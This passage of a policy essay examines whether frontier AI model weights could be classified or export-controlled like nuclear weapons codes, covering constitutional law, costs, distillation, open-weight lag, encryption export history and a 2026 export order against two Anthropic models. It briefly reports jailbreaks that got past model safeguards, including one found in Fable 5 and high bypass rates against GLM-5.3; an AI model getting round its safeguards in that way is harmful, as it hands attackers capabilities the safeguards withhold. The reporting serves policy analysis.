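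But this reasoning fits poorly with the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information. The government would have to claim that weights contain knowledge people can extract, to bring them under the Act, and also that they express nothing and merely operate a machine, to avoid First Amendment protection. A court could accept both claims, since a file can store information without being anyone's message. But the second will become harder to defend as researchers learn to interpret neurons, and a company's lawyers would certainly point out the tension between the two.

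Even if the weights are not speech, the text that people produce with them probably is. Mark and Scher think courts will treat a chatbot as a tool that amplifies its user's speech, and that listeners have rights too. On those grounds, a company could challenge an order that stopped it from answering physics questions. An order against releasing the weights would be easier to defend. An engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but in 2008 an Arizona court let the indictment stand.

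Classifying AI research would be harder than restricting the weights. If Congress made new training methods secret from creation, as it did with bomb physics, Mark and Scher believe enforcing the law would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, and they doubt speculative dangers from AI would meet that standard. That doubt applies less to a model that can reproduce warhead secrets, because the harm would be the same one that persuaded Warren.

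They also find that no agency currently has the power to classify AI research, and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. LawAI rates it "somewhat unlikely" that the government will use the Atomic Energy Act to license models without new legislation. Its memorandum describes how the Department of Energy could declare that any model failing certain safety criteria was likely to produce Restricted Data, and then require the company to have a permit like those that businesses already need for access to nuclear secrets. LawAI expects First Amendment challenges to both the permit scheme and the Act itself. In June 2026, the government instead used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, creating what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system.

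Courts allow some licensing of speech if the rules contain safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. The nuclear regulation on private information falls short because it sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building such safeguards into any licensing system anyway, which seems sensible while the law is unsettled. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, presents Mark and Scher's project under the title *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) and describes it as a starting point.

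### Who would pay?

If the government classified the weights of a commercial model, the company might lose its main product, whereas nobody loses a business when the government classifies a weapons code. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but the regulation on privately generated Restricted Data does not provide for payment.

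Congress has dealt with a similar problem in patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security, even when the government has no stake in the invention. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation for the damage and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

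The Atomic Energy Act also has a narrower rule for patents. It bars patents on inventions "useful solely" in atomic weapons, and it promised compensation to people who already held such patents. A general-purpose model has many uses, so it is far from "useful solely" in weapons.

Under the patent system, an AI company with paying customers could prove what secrecy had cost it more easily than most inventors, because it could show its accounts. An inventor whose idea has never been on the market struggles to prove a loss. However, the Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications, and companies usually protect weights as trade secrets instead of trying to patent them, so they would have to sue directly under the Fifth Amendment.

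The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. It is harder to determine whether the government has taken them, and two wartime cases suggest that the answer depends on what officials do with the property. In 1943 the government seized a coal mine to prevent a strike and kept it running, and the Court later made it pay the owner's losses. In 1942 officials had ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The Court held in 1958 that the government owed those owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines.

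If the government seized a company's weights and used them itself, its position would be the same as in the coal case. If it only forbade the company to sell access, it could cite the wartime closure of the gold mines. It would also argue that nobody has a right to profit from spreading nuclear secrets, and that the company's property still had value because it could serve cleared customers. The company would answer that the mines closed only for the length of a war, whereas nuclear secrecy has no fixed end, and that it had invested because it reasonably expected to be able to sell a lawful product. Courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action, so the outcome would depend heavily on how much of the business remained.

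Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify in any licensing law when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A rule that applied before training began would be easier to defend than an order against a model already in use, because by then the company has spent the money and its customers rely on the product. The company's claim grows with each new user.

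## Does the value of model weights depend on wide use?

A nuclear weapons code has no customers and does its job if a small cleared staff can run it and trust the results. Most of the revenue from a frontier model, however, comes from users outside the company. If weights lose most of their value when few people can use them, secrecy costs far more for AI than for weapons codes.

### Who pays for a weapons code

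NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program writes the American weapons codes and buys the supercomputers that run them. According to the Department of Energy's *Detail by Appropriation*, Congress gave the program $850.0 million for fiscal year 2025 and $866.0 million for 2026, and the administration has requested $909.8 million for 2027. The 2026 amount is about 4 percent of the weapons budget. Congress normally sets NNSA's funding each year through two laws, a defense authorization act and an energy and water appropriations act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

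For that money the government gets design studies, maintenance analyses, help with dismantling old warheads, and much of the evidence behind a yearly report to the President and Congress on stockpile reliability. The program also helps intelligence agencies assess foreign weapons. NNSA's sites employ about 60,000 people, only some of whom run the codes, and doubling the number of users would not make a warhead more reliable.

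The codes do depend on a mass market for the hardware they run on. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* explains that the program built its abilities on commercially available computing technology, and that the industry is now moving away from the program's needs and toward general consumer markets. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore, cost about $620 million, and would presumably have cost far more if NNSA had been the only customer for that kind of hardware. But the codes can stay secret while their owners buy chips whose development other customers helped fund.

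### Who pays for a frontier model

More than a billion people now use AI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. It still had an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $17.6 billion in three months. Investors cover such losses because they expect sales to grow.

Government contracts are tiny by comparison. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Measured against Anthropic's latest quarter, the ceiling of one contract is

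$200 million ÷ $17,000 million ≈ 1.2 percent.

Anthropic took in that much in about 26 hours. The weapons codes program's 2026 budget would equal less than five days of Anthropic's sales.

If the government classified a developer's models and allowed only cleared users, the Treasury would have to replace the money from customers and probably from investors too. Anthropic's third-quarter spending is equivalent to about $70 billion a year, but a good part of that must pay for computers that answer the public's questions, which a classified-only developer would not need. The table shows three guesses at how much of the spending would remain.

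| Share of Anthropic's spending still needed | Cost per year | Compared with the 2026 budget for weapons codes and their computers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $7.0 billion | 8 times |
| 25 percent | $17.6 billion | 20 times |
| 50 percent | $35.1 billion | 41 times |

The figure in the last row is more than the $32.8 billion the administration requested for all of NNSA in 2027. Even the figure in the first row is about 25 times what NNSA is spending on AI, which was about $283 million for 2026, including purchases of commercial tools, according to the AI tables in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The request for 2027 is $225 million.

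The administration asked for a 35 percent increase in the weapons budget for 2027, to $27.4 billion, so a determined Congress could fund the first row and perhaps the second. Paying every year would be harder. An old weapons code keeps much of its value because the warheads it describes are still in the stockpile, but a model is no longer at the frontier once its developer falls behind.

The government currently avoids the cost of training its own models by using classified copies of commercial ones. These copies are cheap because paying customers and investors have covered most of the cost of training. The Pentagon therefore depends on the wide use of these models, even when its own copy is on a secret network.

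### What users provide besides money

People mostly use AI models to get work done, and some of that work requires access to the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model on July 17 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company planned to publish the weights by July 27 so that other organizations could run the model on their own machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists further advantages of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to a task, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights, including some of AISI's own.

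Outside users also find faults in language models. For a weapons code, paid staff do this work. The Verification and Validation part of NNSA's program checks that the code solves its equations precisely and that the results agree with real-world observations. Developers of language models also test them before release, but the range of possible questions is too wide for any staff to cover. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that the companies themselves call many of their evaluations benign proxies and accept that a good score does not guarantee value in a real operation.

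It is easy to overstate what ordinary users contribute. A few skilled researchers found the prompt that made ChatGPT output training text, after millions of ordinary users had missed it. That supports giving capable outsiders access, which is much more limited than releasing a model to everyone.

Weapons codes can gain from outsiders as well, as the Narath group noted in arguing for less secrecy.

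### Value without a mass market

Claude Mythos Preview did valuable work even though the public could not buy it. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. It could find software vulnerabilities and build working attacks on them without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and RUSI reports that some people thought the restricted release was a publicity stunt.

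Restricted releases go back to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it for disinformation. Conner reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, at the government's request. The executive order of June 2026 refers to "trusted partners", who get new models only after the government has previewed them.

Developers also benefit from models before releasing them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. A classified laboratory with enough computers and researchers could use its best model in the same way, without any customers.

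Model weights can be valuable without wide use, but sales pay for their development. Anthropic could afford to hold Mythos Preview back because it was selling other models.

The limited releases also resemble the rules for weapons codes only loosely. The Glasswing partners were outside organizations using the model to protect software that the public relies on. Under the rules for weapons codes, each user would have needed a clearance and a need to know, and a company repairing its own product would struggle to show the latter. The value came from restricting access, but access was still much wider than nuclear rules would have allowed.

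### Use without the file

Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, makes the best case that wide use and secrecy can go together. Almost all uses of AI, including most research inside the companies, do not require direct access to the weights. Because the weights are so large, engineers can make them hard to steal by limiting how fast data leaves a building. Brundage imagines security measures that customers would hardly notice: weights could leave a data center only if several people agreed, guards would stand outside, and equipment on each cable would let through only certain kinds of message.

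Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study of weight security, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that even the strictest of RAND's five security levels would not put a whole company into a sealed facility, because most of the company's work does not need the full weights of a frontier model.

This is a strong reply to the claim that billions of users make secrecy impossible. It supports keeping the weights secret while selling the model's answers, but not treating weights exactly as the government treats weapons codes, whose results are normally secret too. Lasnex is the closer nuclear precedent, because it is still under export control although much of its output is no longer secret.

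Staffing is a problem under either rule. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top AI researchers came originally from China, and background checks can take months or years. Brundage thinks that requiring a clearance for everyone at the frontier companies is not viable because the companies depend on so many noncitizens. Giving only a small group access to the weights would avoid most of these problems but slow research somewhat.

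Brundage supports the case for secrecy with the example of the private keys that secure internet commerce. These keys would be worth billions to a thief and billions of people rely on them every day, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. Nevo draws the opposite lesson, because decades of trial and error have shown that a computer can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, and there is no such assurance for an AI system connected to the internet.

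Nevo seems right about where the two cases differ. Cryptographers design a signature to reveal nothing useful about the key, whereas a chatbot's answers are supposed to pass on the model's abilities to customers.

### What the answers give away

Distillation can copy some of a model's behavior without anyone stealing its weight file. Someone sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains another model on the pairs to make each recorded answer more likely. The new model's weights may be quite different from the original's, but it behaves more like the original on questions of that kind.

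The amount of data is small enough to make limits on traffic rather ineffective. Take a hypothetical 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes of text per token:

100,000 × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 0.8 gigabytes.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, come to 2,000 gigabytes, 2,500 times as much data as Wen Ho Lee copied at Los Alamos. A data center's operators could stop that file from leaving without ever noticing the model's answers going out, which would amount to slightly less text than Lee copied.

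Weapons codes can be imitated in much the same way. Livermore trained AI models on HYDRA simulations to quickly approximate the code's results. Someone with enough output from a secret code could do the same. The law prevents this by keeping the output secret, but a company that sells its model's answers can't do that.

A public service may also leak a small part of the model's weights. AI Frontiers reports that researchers extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Brundage regards this as a design mistake that engineers can fix. Distillation is harder to prevent, because most defenses against it would also make the product less useful.

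Observers disagree about how much distillation achieves. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model from o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Brundage had not seen conclusive evidence of this and noted that R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. The newsletter Interconnects AI argues that people who credit distillation for the progress of Chinese models overlook reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that let a model learn by trial and error. If developers can build such tasks for the skills that important tests measure, Chinese companies can keep up without distilling other companies' models.

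Distillation also transfers only what the answers contain. A buyer who asks for help with programming gets a model that is better at programming but gains little of the original's knowledge of nuclear physics. To extract weapons secrets, someone would have to get the model to output them, and a filter can block many of those answers. Guarding the weights and filtering the public service therefore protects knowledge covered by the Atomic Energy Act better than it protects general ability. This protection is still weaker than that of a weapons code, because the filter has to catch every dangerous answer and anyone can keep trying.

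### How long would the secret last?

Secrecy is worth less if other developers soon publish something equivalent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

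Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result from an index of combined scores made by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, and its *Open-weight models* collects earlier estimates. A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with private ones.

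| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
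| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers can train toward questions they have seen. The general figures may therefore somewhat understate the lead of closed models. They also count from the day a company put its model on sale, and as Raschka notes, a laboratory may have reached the same score privately before that. A government that kept a model secret from the end of training would get a longer lead.

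Part of the cybersecurity gap is deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. Other companies have been less careful. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released about five months after Mythos Preview, can also build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

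The secrets in nuclear weapons codes last for decades, partly because rivals cannot repeat the American nuclear tests behind them. But a rival AI developer can train on much the same public text as an American one and have a model about as good within months.

A gap of a few months can be valuable. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Project Glasswing used its five months that way. If Mythos Preview had gone straight onto a classified network, software companies would have had the same five months without the model they needed to prepare.

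Someone who favors classification might also reply that the gap is short because closed models are on sale. If they were withdrawn, followers could no longer distill them or see from them what is possible. This might well lengthen the gap, though by less if Interconnects AI is right about how Chinese companies keep up. It would also send customers to open models. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that Singapore's national AI program builds on it. Closed developers already worry about free competition. Interconnects AI thinks they need a meaningful lead to sustain their revenue, and the research firm SemiAnalysis has described a future in which open models catch up as disastrous for their profit margins. A classified-only developer would be just as exposed, because Congress would ask why it should pay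 billions for a model only slightly better than a free one.

None of these figures measures nuclear knowledge, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity tests. How long a nuclear secret would last depends on how it got into the weights. If the government trained a model on classified warhead data, rivals without that data could not catch up by building a better general model, and the secret might last as long as those in the weapons codes. If a commercial model derived the secret from public physics, an open-weight model of similar ability could probably do the same, and classifying the first model's weights might protect the secret for only a few months.

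## What happened when general-purpose software was controlled like a weapon?

The United States has never announced that it classified a commercial model's weights, so the closest precedent is export law, a milder kind of control. Since the 1990s the government has applied it at least three times to software that ordinary people and companies use. Export law forbids sending a listed item abroad, or releasing it to foreigners, without a license. Americans may still own the item, sell it to each other and discuss it in public, but they may not freely do any of these things with a weapons code.

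### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, so the government put it on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks, missiles and equipment for designing nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted to export it needed a license from the State Department. The entry covered any software that could keep information secret, with a few exceptions for uses such as checking passwords or protecting bank machines.

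By the early 1990s that description also fitted web browsers, email programs and office software. The government did not try to keep all of these at home. From 1992 it let companies export mass-market software after a quick review if the keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values, few enough that someone with a roomful of computers can try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit keys in North America and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

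In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same search would have taken those computers about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine it had built for under $250,000. The government repeatedly raised the limit, but faster computers kept making it look too low.

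| From | What American companies could sell in most countries without an individual license |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| December 1996 | Software with 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop products that let officials recover the keys |
| December 1998 | Software with 56-bit keys, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Retail software with keys of any length, after one technical review |

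People who gave away strong encryption on the internet had to keep foreigners from downloading it. MIT began distributing the email encryption program PGP in 1994. It asked visitors to confirm that they were American or Canadian but didn't check their answers, and copies soon turned up abroad.

### Daniel Bernstein's program

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system. A hash function condenses a message into a short code, and anyone could legally export one, but the encryption system was classed as a munition. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish the program and a paper explaining it, and the department said he did. After he sued in 1995, it conceded that he could publish the paper.

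Officials had trouble separating papers from programs in other cases too. In 1994 the State Department decided that Phil Karn, an engineer, could export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP used this distinction to publish its source code as a set of books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. Nobody could do that with a frontier model, because a trillion weights would fill 500 million pages at 2,000 numbers to a page.

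Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The rules set no deadline for a decision and gave applicants no way to challenge a refusal in court.

The government was already changing the rules. At the end of 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Clinton wrote in the order that the software must be controlled because of what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey. The Commerce Department does not normally control software that anyone can get for free, but it made an exception for encryption, so Bernstein still needed a license to post Snuffle on the internet. Patel ruled against the new rules too, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco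 upheld her decision two to one.

The appeals court withdrew its Bernstein opinion in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. Before it could do so, the Commerce Department issued rules in January 2000 that let programmers post encryption source code if they emailed the government its internet address. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's suit in 2003. But a different appeals court held in April 2000, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

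Bernstein is a weaker precedent for AI companies than its reputation suggests. The withdrawn opinion rested on the fact that cryptographers read and write source code to explain ideas to one another, which nobody does with model weights, and the judges were careful not to extend it to all software. Patel's objections to the licensing procedure would carry over more easily, because they do not depend on anyone reading the file.

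The encryption controls achieved part of what the intelligence agencies wanted. For most of the 1990s, people outside North America who used American software usually got keys that a well-equipped agency could break. Their banks and shops relied on the same weak keys for protection against criminals. Programmers never removed these "export-grade" keys from some software after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that made browsers and websites fall back on them.

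### A number for model weights

The Commerce Department first tried to control AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also created a new entry on the control list, numbered 4E091, for the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish the file. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. If a data center had 100,000 chips and each sustained 10^15 operations per second, training at the threshold would take

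10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

A company would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with an exception for companies based in the United States or a group of close allies. It would not have needed one to sell the model's answers from an American data center. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the rule applied to the weights and not to use of the model.

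The rule exempted open-weight models, no matter how much computing went into training them. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a file after its developer has published it. The Commerce Department also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if it was over the threshold. The rule would therefore have covered fewer models each time a developer published a stronger open-weight model. In 1996, by contrast, the department had controlled encryption programs even when anyone could download them.

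Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). Legal writers describe the rule's status differently. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded in May 2025, while Mayer Brown and Reddie, writing in June 2026, describe it as unenforced. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, puts the rescission at the start of Trump's term, which is several months too early.

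If the rule had survived, it might have missed most of the models it was meant for. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The count apparently includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), where one participant noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. The threshold might therefore still have covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but few of the others.

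Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms and that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

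A lower threshold would also go out of date. Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10^26 operations when the rule appeared would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, which would cancel nearly all of the cut that Anthropic proposes. Under a fixed limit on training, progress makes the uncontrolled product stronger, whereas under the 40-bit limit on encryption, progress made the exportable product nearly worthless, and ordinary customers came to need the controlled one.

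A government could measure a model's ability instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that this one ignores what the model later learns through reinforcement learning. Another drawback for export officials is that only the developer can calculate it.

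### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, like Mythos Preview, went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, then found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards, in Fable 5. The White House learned of the finding within days.

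At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required the company to get a license before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

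The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license. The department has used these notices fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect without a published rule or a public comment period. The State Department had defined encryption by its function, and the Diffusion Rule had defined models by their training, but Lutnick named two products without defining the controlled technology. Another developer could not have told from the letter whether its model was likely to be next.

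Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, that same evening. Its other models remained available.

The government never published its evidence, so its reasons are known mainly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak, and compared the result to a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Fable 5 was the first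 test of an executive order on AI that Trump had signed ten days earlier. Officials thought Anthropic had not taken them seriously.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, without details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases.

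Anthropic's own later tests supported its position on the main technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of the episode, reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could do the same. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

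*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests for deciding whether to control a model. Under an incremental risk test, a model needs controlling only if it adds to what adversaries can already do. Under a capability test, having a dangerous ability is enough. Anthropic's defense works only under the first test. Hoefer sees merit in the second, since nobody can take back an ability after it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Nuclear secrecy rules lean toward the first test, because officials must consider whether information is already widely known before they classify it.

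Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company. If the report was true, the government was mainly worried about that group, and the dispute over how ordinary the jailbreak was did not address this worry.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he exempted Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that the department had assessed the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to customers until July 1, the day after he lifted the license requirement for both models.

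In those 18 days Anthropic trained a new output filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also raised more false alarms in routine programming. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Someone who approves of the controls could fairly argue that a blunt order produced a repair and substantial cooperation in under three weeks, when a voluntary scheme might have taken months. But hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product over a fault which, as far as anyone has shown, gave attackers nothing new.

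### Is it an export if no file moves?

Throughout the episode the weights stayed on the servers that ran the model, and customers received only answers. The lawyers disagree about whether giving someone an answer counts as exporting the model.

Export law covers both sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats a deemed export as an export to that person's home country, so if a Canadian engineer in California downloads controlled chip designs, that counts as an export to Canada. Lutnick used both ideas to cover foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States.

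The Harvard Law Review essay assumes, for argument's sake, that the models are controlled technology, but concludes that calling a customer's access to them a release is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department's export bureau explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one because it does not reveal the technology. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 sees no weights, architecture or source code. The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown counts three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on ever since and which the bureau still had on its website.

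Commerce's best answer is that access might amount to gradual release if a foreign laboratory can copy Fable 5's abilities by training its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic can't easily object, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and others were distilling its models.

The essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly leaves out object code, although a patient engineer can work back from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make answering questions a release either. The comparison is good and, if anything, understates the case against Commerce, because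 reverse engineering recovers an approximation of the original code, while distillation produces different weights. However, distillation may well take less skill, and the essay's argument relies partly on how laborious the copying is.

Rozenshtein suggests a way around the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might therefore be technology, and the company would clearly have released it to the user. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick controlled the models rather than particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone build. Answers the model has not yet written are also, at most, potential access.

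The two authorities Lutnick cited were also an odd fit for the ban. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers sales that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the ban applied equally to Canadians and Britons. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for evidence of such a risk and whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice that the first authority requires. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Representative Liccardo, also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

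In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' remote use of listed technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists, but the department's three opinions also suggest that it lacks the power.

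Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. It had been building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access with everyone else. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. It also argued that a model's output is informational material of a kind Congress has protected in sanctions law. A week later the department withdrew the requirement Legion was challenging.

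The Diffusion Rule would not have helped the government much had it still been in force, because it controlled weights and Fable 5's customers never received any. It would have applied more naturally to Anthropic's engineers, since giving a foreign employee the weights is probably a release, as the Harvard essay notes. Rozenshtein also considers weights the cleanest fit for export law. A ban on releasing weights to foreigners would not restrict customers, but it would shut out some of the people who build and repair the models. In June, those people included researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

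### Sorting customers by nationality

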